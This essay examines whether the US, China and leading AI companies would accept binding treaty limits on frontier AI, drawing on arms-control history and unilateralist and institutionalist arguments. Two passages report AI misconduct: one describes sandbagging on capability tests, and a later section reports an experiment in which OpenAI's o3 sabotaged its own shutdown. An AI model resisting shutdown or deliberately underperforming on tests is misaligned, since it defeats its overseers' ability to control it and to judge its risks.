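# Whether leading states and firms accept binding limits on their own advanced capabilities

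## What a binding limit is, and who leads in frontier AI

A binding limit on an advanced capability is a restriction, set by treaty or law, on what a state or company may do with its most powerful technology. States have negotiated such limits on warships, poison gas and nuclear missiles for more than a century. Some researchers and campaigners now want them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a limit achieves little unless the leading states and companies accept it. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that it is hard to call a ban a success if most countries ratify it but the countries that make the weapon stay out. In frontier AI, the leaders are the United States, China and a small number of companies, most of them American.

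### Kinds of limit

A binding limit imposes a legal duty, unlike a pledge, which its maker may drop at will. The 2010 New START treaty obliged the United States and Russia to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads each. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is a pledge, which Beijing could withdraw without breaking any treaty. In AI, the European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that train the largest models. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised, without any legal duty, not to build or release a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set themselves.

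How much the legal form matters is disputed. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that it has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds. States broke a binding ban on poison gas in the First World War, while Washington and Moscow, with no formal agreement, held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. In their account, states comply because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. But much of their evidence concerns conduct in war, including James Morrow's study of law-of-war violations in 48 wars, and a peacetime cap on what a country may build is a different case. The legal form matters a great deal for companies, because they answer to courts.

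A capability limit restricts what an actor may build or possess. Many other rules only govern how a capability is used or require its owner to disclose something about it. New START's ceiling was a capability limit, while a 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of long-range missile launches is a disclosure rule. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train an AI model would be a capability limit. Under the AI Act, a company whose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train normally has extra duties to test for risks and report serious incidents, but it may still build a bigger model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and points to such transparency measures as a tool that states used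 throughout the Cold War.

Limits can also apply to everyone or only to others. New START set the same ceilings for both parties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, with a loose duty to negotiate disarmament, and forbids every other member to have them. An AI equivalent of New START would set the same training cap for American and Chinese developers. American export controls are already one-sided, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty is. Since 2022 they have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips while leaving American companies free to buy them. A government's support for limits on others is therefore poor evidence that it would accept the same limits itself.

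Finally, a numerical ceiling permits a capability up to some amount, whereas a ban permits none. New START set a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, while the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. In AI, a cap on training compute would be a ceiling. An open letter in 2025 demanded a ban, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work). Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have obeyed complete bans better than rules with exceptions, because everyone can see what is forbidden. The American and Soviet ceilings were intricate and still worked for a time, but they had only two parties and applied to building weapons in peacetime. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would share those conditions.

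### How a state becomes bound, and how it leaves

A state is usually bound by a treaty's terms only once it has ratified the treaty, which is the formal act of consent, and the treaty has entered into force. Signing commits it only to not defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Before ratifying a treaty, a US president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, 34 can block a treaty, and no party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, and the United States has never ratified it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. The Communist Party controls that body, so a treaty the leadership wants faces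 no comparable hurdle.

American presidents can also bind the country under international law through an executive agreement, which does not need the two-thirds vote. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own powers, others on a statute that needs only a simple majority in each house of Congress. Congress used such a statute to approve the 1972 agreement with Moscow that froze the number of missile launchers. For arms control, however, a law dating from 1961 requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The law's drafters had no reason to consider whether a cap on commercial data centres would count as a limit on armaments.

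A state can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give notice, which is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The US Constitution has no provision on who may withdraw the country from a treaty. Presidents have done so without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did when he gave notice on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an earlier withdrawal without ruling on its merits. A treaty may also expire, as New START did in February 2026. If one party commits a serious breach, international law allows the other to suspend or end the agreement.

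### Why a company's position differs

A state can impose a limit on a company that never agreed to it. An American company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor, and if it runs one without a licence, the government can fine it, take it to court or shut the plant. An AI company can lobby against a law, challenge it in court or threaten to move abroad, but it has no veto.

The United Nations Security Council can order states to act, but the United States and China are permanent members, and either can veto a resolution alone. When the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed the resolution that called on it to comply. A leading state is therefore bound only by limits it consents to, and its domestic law and politics and the likely reaction of others then hold it to them.

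In AI the two cases overlap. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A US president who agreed to an international cap would be promising to restrict computers that the government mostly does not own. Keeping that promise would require a domestic law that binds the companies, much as Congress had to pass a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

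### Who leads in late 2026

Among companies, the lead changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from all developers, published a new version of its combined index on 27 October. The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on, make up 60% of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and the two companies filled the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 50. Google then took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon but lost it in November to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

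Even that result depends on the settings. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra late in the month, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 still led the index at maximum effort, but that the leading models tied at 62 on a lower setting. The winner also varies by test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they thought it bad at software engineering. A comparison in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* shows Fable 5.2 beating the older GPT-6 Astra on a coding test by 69.9% to 65.5%, and Gemini 4 Carbon winning a test of business workflows. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the lead, with Anthropic narrowly in front on the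 combined index at the end of November. All of these figures cover models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one in-house.

The ranking of countries is steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to about December 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. The article attributes part of the gap's recent widening to the index's new tests, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

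Chinese state media describe a much closer race. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the smallest on record. Such a percentage depends heavily on the scale used. Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In the week of 12 to 18 October, Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was sixteenth with 1,488, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That gap is 2.4%, and under the usual rating formula voters would prefer the leader about 55 times in 100. On the Artificial Analysis index later that month, the best Chinese model scored 21% below the leader. Users asking everyday questions may well notice little difference, but the harder tests matter more for a limit on the most dangerous abilities.

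The American advantage is far larger in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute at roughly 16 to 1, more than double what Epoch AI's shares imply. Any such count is rough because of smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate supplied about a third of China's total compute through 2025.

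### What a limit on AI could act on

A limit must apply to something both sides can recognise, and "AI" is too vague. The exact wording also matters, as older treaties show. Lamberth and Scharre recall that the pre-1914 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed.

Training compute is the easiest thing to count. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by running it over vast amounts of text and other data. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations required as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twelve times the threshold in the AI Act.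 An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has, and for how long, can estimate the largest training run it could carry out, even before the model exists. But as methods improve, the same compute produces more capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous for getting strong results from few chips, and developers can also train a model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation. A cap on compute would therefore allow more capable models every year unless the parties kept lowering it.

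Limits could instead apply to tested abilities, for example by forbidding a developer to keep or continue training a model that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Such a rule addresses the feared harm more directly, but the test comes after at least part of the training, when the developer may already have a model with that ability. Test results can also mislead, because a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and which thezvi raises as a worry about GPT-6.2 Astra.

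A limit could also apply to automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. People who expect the fastest progress to come from this research would put the limit there. The limit would be hard to draw because, to outsiders, work on AI training software would look much like other software work. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 directed more than a thousand subordinate AI agents for eight days and produced a working computer operating system, and a company could assign the same agents to its own training software.

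Companies already set their own limits on deployment, meaning who may use a finished model and for what. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic sells one underlying model to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos. These rules keep a capability from others but let the developer keep it in full, so they are capability limits only in a weak sense. A leader gives up much less by accepting them than by accepting limits on its own capabilities.

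### What it means to accept a limit

The question is whether the United States, China or a leading AI company would accept a binding limit on its own frontier AI that also applies to its rivals, and on what terms. "Accept" can mean several things. A government may sign or even ratify a limit that does not yet constrain it, because it has no plans to build anything above the limit. It may keep obeying once the limit blocks a system that it wants and could have. The Soviet Union did not do this with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which it ratified but violated by running a large secret germ-weapons programme. Or a government may stay in the agreement after circumstances change, such as when a new rival appears outside it or a new president considers it a predecessor's mistake. For a company, accepting a limit can mean supporting a law before it passes, obeying it when a foreign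 competitor does not have to, or not lobbying for its repeal.

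## The unilateralist case against binding limits

Many American strategists hold the unilateralist view that a leading state should refuse all binding limits and keep its freedom to secure its own interests. The columnist Charles Krauthammer gave the best-known statement of this view in the early 2000s. In *A New Type of Realism*, published in The National Interest, he wrote that the United States should work with others where possible but never be "hostage to others" on matters of vital interest.

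The view has shaped policy. The University of Maryland study *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (CISSM, 2019) says that George W. Bush's administration considered formal arms control unnecessary and dangerous. Much of the theory came from the strategist Colin Gray. Defense Secretary James Mattis called Gray "the most near-faultless strategist alive today" when he introduced the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020). In 2026, writers drawing on Gray applied the argument to AI.

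### Who keeps a treaty

Unilateralists start from the premise that courts, reporters and opposition parties can expose a democratic government that breaks a treaty, while a police state has no such watchdogs. Krauthammer used this point in 2001 against a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In *The Bush Doctrine* (first published in the Weekly Standard, later in the Washington Examiner), he wrote that a government can make germ weapons in a bunker or a closet, and that nobody would find them in a police state. He concluded that the plan would restrict only open societies, "precisely the countries that we do not worry about". He also feared that inspectors visiting American vaccine laboratories would learn things that could help an enemy make more effective germs.

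*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) extends the argument to a century of treaties. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that is deeply sceptical of arms control. One of her cases is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The State Department declared Russia in violation in 2014 and Russia then expanded the forbidden activity, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2019. She adds that the United States often limits itself more than the law requires. For example, it has refrained from nuclear tests since the 1990s, although the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty.

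In *No Losers*, the nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty while Russia was complying with it, and left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying. A partner may therefore find an American signature unreliable too, because of the risk of withdrawal rather than cheating. Perkovich also suggests that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted against the cheater since the signing, in which case the parties might do better to renegotiate.

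A unilateralist can answer that a withdrawal is public, so the other side knows to prepare, while a secret violation gives no warning. Perkovich largely grants the point about political systems, accepting that governments without competing parties or free media may find cheating less risky. It is less clear how often they cheat. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), the defence analyst Brad Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined over four decades. He found a good deal of compliance by many states, but also some states that signed intending to cheat.

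Only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals, so nobody has seen how China behaves under a limit on its most important weapons. Anyone who predicts that China would break a cap on AI has to rely on the behaviour of other dictatorships or on China's conduct in other fields, such as trade.

### What an equal limit costs the leader

A rule that applies to everyone can still burden one party far more than the others. If only one country can build something, a ban on it deprives only that country of a capability. In Dodge's account of the Cold War, Moscow knew it would lose an open contest with the United States, so it used negotiations to restrain American strengths such as missile defence while leaving as much room as possible for its own missile programmes.

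Krauthammer added that the leading state has duties that others do not. *American Unilateralism* (Krauthammer 2003), the printed version of a speech, discussed the 1997 treaty banning landmines. Finland held out, and its prime minister remarked that the ban was convenient for neighbours who wanted Finland to be their landmine. Krauthammer thought the United States was in Finland's position across much of the world. American soldiers, unlike Swedish and Canadian soldiers, faced a possible North Korean invasion. He concluded that the guarantor of peace needs weapons that other countries can do without.

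But a treaty does not have to set equal limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, works very well for the five states it allows to keep the bomb. An agreement can also save the leader money. In a secret 1967 letter, which Perkovich quotes, President Johnson warned the Soviet premier that a race in missile defences and in missiles to defeat them would bring both sides "colossal costs" without making either much safer.

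Unilateralists doubt that a rival would honour terms that keep it behind. Perkovich's own analysis supports this doubt, since he expects a party disadvantaged by an agreement to become interested in cheating or leaving. The United States would then have to choose between offering China terms that allow it to catch up, which weakens the American position, and terms that preserve the gap, which Beijing has a motive to evade. Both sides could avoid this problem if they valued what the limit prevents more than their relative position, but unilateralists think this almost never happens between real enemies.

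### What happens after a violation is found

Even perfect detection of violations would not satisfy these critics, because they doubt that anyone would act on it. Their main example is Germany after the First World War. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army and navy, and for several years the victors could inspect almost anywhere in the country. According to Dodge, Germany evaded the treaty from the start. It called its tanks tractors and moved factories abroad, and from the early 1920s it built ships heavier than the treaty allowed.

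Britain then signed a more permissive naval agreement with Hitler's government in the mid-1930s, and Germany broke that as well. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced 41,700, 19% more. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was supposed to displace 10,000 tons but displaced 14,475. When questions arose about the *Bismarck*, a senior British naval planner who had helped negotiate the agreement replied that the main safeguard was the good faith of the signatories. The British navy did not fully accept the *Bismarck*'s true displacement until seventeen months after it had sunk the ship.

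Dodge quotes the disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who held that inspection had not failed in Germany and that the victors could have enforced the treaty after 1925 but lacked the will. Dodge attributes this lack of will to the incentives of elected leaders. A government that has praised a treaty looks foolish when it admits that the other side is cheating, and it must then ask voters to pay for rearmament.

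Fred Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, worked out the logic in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will deter a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Roberts explains that Iklé distinguished a response that only restores the military balance from one that leaves the cheater worse off than before.

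Suppose that an undetected violation is worth *G* to the cheater and that inspectors catch it with probability *p*. If the injured side responds to detection only by restoring the balance, the cheater expects to gain (1 − *p*)*G*. Even with a 90% chance of detection, that is a tenth of *G*, with no risk of loss. If a penalty *C* follows every detection, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *pC* exceeds (1 − *p*)*G*. At 90% detection, a penalty of one ninth of *G* would be enough. But if the cheater thinks the penalty has only a one in ten chance of following detection, it must be larger than *G* itself. Under these assumptions, better inspection cannot make up for a government's unwillingness to impose the penalty.

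Dodge thinks New START shows the same weakness. Before the Senate approved the treaty, the State Department said the United States could respond to Russian cheating by loading many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later refused inspections and in 2023 suspended the treaty. By her account, the United States used none of the options it had described.

Roberts objects that opponents of arms control treat Iklé's question as if it had no answer. Since 1961, governments have created permanent bodies to investigate complaints about nuclear and chemical weapons and learned to target sanctions more precisely. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. In Iraq, inspections and sanctions also seem to have achieved more than Krauthammer believed when he said in 2002 that the Security Council had done nothing about the country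 for ten years. American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons there after the 2003 invasion.

Unilateralists can answer the Korean case by pointing out that North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Roberts also admits that states often fail to act against violations that do not threaten them. That problem would be smaller in a treaty between the United States and China, because a violation by either would threaten the other.

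Versailles is also a peculiar precedent because the victors imposed it on a defeated Germany, which they disarmed far more than themselves. It shows how hard it is to restrain a determined rival that never accepted the terms. That difficulty counts at least as much against the unilateralists' alternative of denying technology to rivals without their consent.

### Weapons as a symptom of conflict

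Gray believed that arms control fails for a deeper reason that better drafting cannot fix. In *House of Cards* (1992), he reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks that began in 1969, and concluded that agreements had reflected relations between the powers and had done nothing to change them. He called the underlying problem the arms control paradox, which he summarized as "arms control works best when least needed" (quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF 2022, a scholarly roundtable). Countries with strong reasons to fight each other have little interest in giving up the weapons they would fight with, and friendly countries have little to fear from each other's weapons.

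Krauthammer made a similar argument. He asked his readers whether, even at the tensest points of the Cold War, they had ever lain awake worrying that Britain or France could not deter an American nuclear attack. Nobody had, because the danger depends on the intentions of the governments that hold the weapons. On this view, a treaty that limits weapons treats a symptom, and it may distract voters from the hostile aims behind the build-up. Dodge thinks this happened to the democracies in the 1930s, when they debated Germany's compliance and paid too little attention to why Germany wanted the weapons.

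In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the political scientist Robert Jervis replied that hostile states almost always share some military interests, because both can lose a war. If each side's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, whoever fires first gains a large advantage. In a crisis, each side may then attack only because it fears that the other is about to. Both would be safer if their missiles were harder to destroy, however much they disliked each other. Even in the Second World War, the two sides held back from using poison gas against each other.

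Jervis conceded to the other camp that it was no accident that arms control made unprecedented progress just as Mikhail Gorbachev was liberalising the Soviet Union. He also found it hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to undo as soon as it began. Perkovich takes a middle position, in which restraint and political relations improve each other. If he is right, negotiators can start before relations are friendly, but they need some sign that the other side wants a calmer relationship.

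The record partly supports both men. The deepest nuclear cuts came after the Cold War had eased, as Gray would expect. But Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Dodge reports Gray's view that arms control is either impossible or unimportant, so Gray could call such agreements unimportant. This view is hard to test, since any limit that enemies accept can be dismissed as trivial simply because they accepted it. For AI, a better question is whether both governments fear any outcome more than they fear each other.

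### Sovereignty and American leadership

In his speech, Krauthammer accepted that the United States should limit its sovereignty to join the World Trade Organization, because he thought the benefits of free trade were beyond doubt. But he rejected "permanent structural constrictions" in matters of national security, war and the use of American power, and gave the International Criminal Court as an example.

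Lawyers have put this objection in constitutional terms. Jeremy Rabkin argued in *Law Without Nations?* (2005) that constitutional government requires sovereign states, because citizens can hold their own government to account but not an international body. John Bolton, who ran arms control at the State Department from 2001 to 2005, has long made a similar case against what he calls global governance. An AI treaty with its own inspectorate would raise this concern if foreign officials could decide what an American company may build.

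Ratifying a treaty is itself an act of sovereignty, and a later government can usually leave the treaty. Unilateralists reply that leaving is harder in practice than on paper. Dodge recalls that when President Reagan gave up the limits of an unratified arms agreement in 1986, after Soviet violations, some members of Congress wanted to keep observing parts of it. Still, the United States eventually left the treaties it most wanted to leave, so political pressure delays an exit more than it prevents one.

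Krauthammer also claimed that other countries benefit from American freedom of action. In the Washington Examiner essay, he argued that a world with one dominant power is more peaceful than one with several, and he pointed to the alliances that went to war in 1914. The United States, he wrote, supports the weaker side in each region and does not want to conquer anyone. He cited as evidence the fact that countries around the Pacific did not want American forces to leave. On this account, a limit on American power would harm many countries that had not signed it.

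But Perkovich notes that the capabilities the United States needs to defend all its partners, taken together, look deeply threatening to Russia and China. He also reports that many governments now doubt that Washington can be trusted in negotiations.

Krauthammer expected power to win more cooperation than goodwill. Yemen had obstructed American investigators under President Clinton, who consulted allies constantly, but began to cooperate after seeing the war in Afghanistan. In December 2002 he predicted that Turkey, Kuwait and others would join a coalition against Iraq because they knew that the United States was ready to act alone. Kuwait did provide the main base for the invasion, but Turkey's parliament voted in March 2003 not to let American troops attack from its territory.

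### Export controls and the case applied to AI

A leader that cannot trust its rivals to limit themselves can try to keep the technology from them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recommend this for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. According to a note on the first page, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the middle section, on the current state of AI, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. The core of the argument is in the opening and the conclusion and does not depend on that section.

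The authors think China favours international limits on AI for two reasons. First, they expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies escaped it. Second, they think China knows it is behind, especially in the most capable general models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone else while it tried to speed up. The authors want the United States to restrict its adversaries' access to AI, promote American and allied industry, and move "as quickly as possible".

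Whether a limit favours the follower depends on its terms. If a treaty capped everyone at the current American level, Chinese developers would close their gap of about seven months while American developers waited, provided they kept up their pace. If the treaty instead required every developer to stop where it was, and all of them obeyed, the gap would stay the same.

A cap on computing power could be far more lopsided. Epoch AI's figures imply that an equal ceiling at China's level, the extreme case, would require the United States to switch off about 86% of the compute it has added since 2022 and China none, which no American president would accept. The paper does not discuss caps that would preserve the American lead, although its account of Beijing implies that China would either reject those terms or break them.

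The paper also argues that AI cannot be counted like missiles and that proprietary models "make effective verification impossible". That is a fair description of software, because an inspector could not easily tell from a model's files what the model will do, and its owner would hesitate to hand them over. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects that come from a small number of factories.

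Relying on export controls instead of a treaty creates a tension, because the controls only work if officials can track where advanced chips go. If officials can do that well enough to keep chips from China, some of the same methods should help to monitor a treaty. But if smugglers can defeat the controls, they are a weaker alternative to a treaty than they seem.

A defender of export controls can reasonably reply that controls are useful even when some chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that China got a third of its computing power through smugglers, but a rival in that position still pays more for computing power and has less than it wants. Under a treaty, if the leader obeys fully and the follower hides a few large data centres, the leader may lose its position before it finds out. The same amount of hidden hardware would therefore do more damage under a treaty than under an export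 ban, unless the leader kept enough in reserve to recover.

Krauthammer thought it necessary to keep missile and weapons technology from hostile states, but he had little faith that this would succeed, writing that "ultimately the stuff gets through". He therefore wanted to prepare to destroy such weapons by force and to build defences against them. Neither remedy would work easily for AI. An attack on Chinese data centres would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and nobody has a defence that would stop every harmful use of an advanced model.

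Washington also can't carry out denial alone. It needs the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to cooperate, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the best chips. The policy may make a rival more dangerous. Jervis observed that a state which expects its position to get much worse may rationally choose war even when attacking first brings only a small advantage. Perkovich worries that China's leaders could decide their position will worsen with time and move against Taiwan. A policy that aims to keep China permanently behind in a decisive technology would give them one more reason to think so. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that China is already planning to invade Taiwan, and that weakness would tempt it more than pressure would.

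### The assumption that the lead will last

Refusing limits is easiest to defend if the leader can expect to stay ahead. In 2001, Krauthammer was confident that the United States would. He wrote that Russia "does not count", and that if it wanted to waste the remains of its economy on new missiles, the United States could ignore them. He also mocked the idea that American missile defences might provoke China, since China had never had a force that could survive an American attack and strike back.

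About twenty years after Krauthammer wrote, the United States had lost the unrivalled position on which he based his argument. Writers in his own tradition now describe a very different world. Dodge reports a major Chinese nuclear build-up, considers China and Russia effectively allied against the current order, and thinks the United States has become less able to counter them. Perkovich says China is expanding its missile force partly so that it can survive an American first strike, which is close to the reaction that Krauthammer dismissed.

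Dodge blames complacency, arguing that Washington relied on treaties and the hope of better relations when it should have been modernising its forces. That may explain part of the change, but China's economic growth would have paid for a larger arsenal in any case. Perkovich also objects to her remedy because those who want a larger American arsenal have no plausible way to stop Russia and China from responding to it.

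The United States leads China by months in AI models and by much more in chips. A unilateralist can reasonably argue that a short lead is a reason to hurry and doesn't justify signing anything that might shorten it. But the unilateralist also has to explain what happens if China catches up anyway. The United States would then face an equal rival with no agreed limits and have less to offer in exchange for them. Dodge and Hochberg do not describe that situation. Their recommendation assumes that speed and export controls together will prevent it.

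### The assumption that the leader's own systems are safe

Krauthammer's view that weapons are only as dangerous as the people who control them worked reasonably well for nuclear missiles, which do nothing until someone launches them. But control over nuclear forces was never complete. Jervis recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer had an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. By one account, President Kennedy feared a human error somewhere down the line more than the Soviet leader's intentions. American superiority in warheads did not protect against such an error.

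An advanced AI system could act against its owner's wishes. The middle section of Dodge and Hochberg, which Claude largely wrote, raises this possibility and cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of tasks and then tried to shut it down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow it, and still did so in 7 when it had one. The experiment shows that a developer's instructions do not guarantee control, but it is weak evidence of how often current systems would misbehave in ordinary use, because the test was artificial and the model is now old.

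The paper treats the danger of a model resisting control as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading. But such a model is dangerous first of all to the company that trained it and the country where it runs. Export controls do not reduce that danger, and moving as quickly as possible could increase it by leaving less time for testing. The paper's conclusion calls for speed without mentioning this problem.

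A unilateralist could correctly reply that Congress can regulate American laboratories without China's permission, and domestic regulation would keep foreign inspectors out. But a strict domestic rule slows American companies while their Chinese rivals carry on, which is the same outcome that unilateralists fear from a treaty that China ignores. The choice then depends on how the danger from a country's own systems compares with the danger of falling behind. If careful testing takes a few weeks, a country with a seven-month lead can do it alone and stay ahead. If making these systems safe would take years, the United States could do it alone only by giving up its lead, and it would have a strong reason to want China to stop as well.

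## Why a leading power might gain by binding itself

The United States has nevertheless accepted limits on its own power several times, including in years when no other country was close to being as powerful. This is self-binding, a leader's deliberate acceptance of limits in return for something it values. Scholars disagree about what that is. The leader may want other countries to accept its dominance so that it lasts. It may want to hold a rival back where the rival is stronger, or to join the rival in shutting everyone else out. Or it may face a danger that its lead cannot remove, in which case the unilateralist argument is weakest.

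### Restraint that makes dominance last

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines what the winners of great wars did with their new power. In Ikenberry's account, a victorious state can dominate the others, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to build an order they will accept. An accepted order should last longer and take less force to maintain. But weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them, and a promise alone will not reassure them, because the leader could break it as soon as doing so served its interests.

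The leader can reassure weaker states by joining institutions that make its power harder to use arbitrarily, such as alliances and trade rules that also apply to the leader. In exchange, the weaker states commit to arrangements that suit the leader and are hard to leave later. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, whose rules "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the law restricts what the winner may do and the loser can expect another chance.

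Ikenberry's main case is the period from 1944 to 1951, when the European powers were exhausted and the United States led the way in founding the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions, including the International Monetary Fund. He thinks two conditions made this possible. The first was an enormous gap in power, which meant that Washington could give up short-term gains and the Europeans had much to fear from being dominated or abandoned. The second was that the main parties were democracies. Foreigners can follow a democracy's internal debates and lobby its government, which makes its commitments easier to believe. Britain attempted something similar after the Napoleonic Wars, but its partners were mostly autocracies, and Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric foreign policy showed how unreliable an autocracy's promises could be.

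The strongest evidence for the theory comes from the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many observers expected Japan and Western Europe to drift away from the United States or combine against it, but they did neither. Ikenberry reports another possible explanation from some realists, who think the United States was too strong for anyone to balance against. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's book, Schweller calls it a "hugely successful first step" but is sceptical that binding institutions explain as much as Ikenberry claims.

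The institutions also bound the United States rather loosely. Ikenberry concedes that it tried to tie others down while leaving itself as free as possible. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. Ikenberry (2019) reconsidered his argument in *Reflections on After victory* in light of that war and China's rise.

For a limit on AI, the more serious difficulty is that the post-war institutions governed how the United States used its power but did not cap its armed forces or nuclear arsenal. They show that a leader may accept rules on use, which is a smaller concession than a limit on capability. The partners were also mostly allies. An American government that followed Ikenberry's logic might start by guaranteeing its allies access to American models and a say in the rules, which would not require any agreement with Beijing. An agreement with China would lack both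 conditions that helped in 1945, because China is a one-party state and a close competitor in AI models.

### Limits that hold back a rival

A leading power can also use a treaty to stay ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, links the aims of arms control to beliefs about why wars start. Those who blame arms manufacturers and military culture want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want to limit those weapons, an aim he calls stability. Those who blame aggressive states want peaceful states to remain stronger, an aim he calls advantage.

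A state can gain an advantage from an agreement that sets lower ceilings for its rival, or equal ceilings on a weapon that helps the rival more. An agreement can also postpone a contest until conditions improve, or shift it from numbers, where the rival may be better, to quality. Dodge accuses Moscow of negotiating this way during the Cold War, and Maurer finds that American officials did the same.

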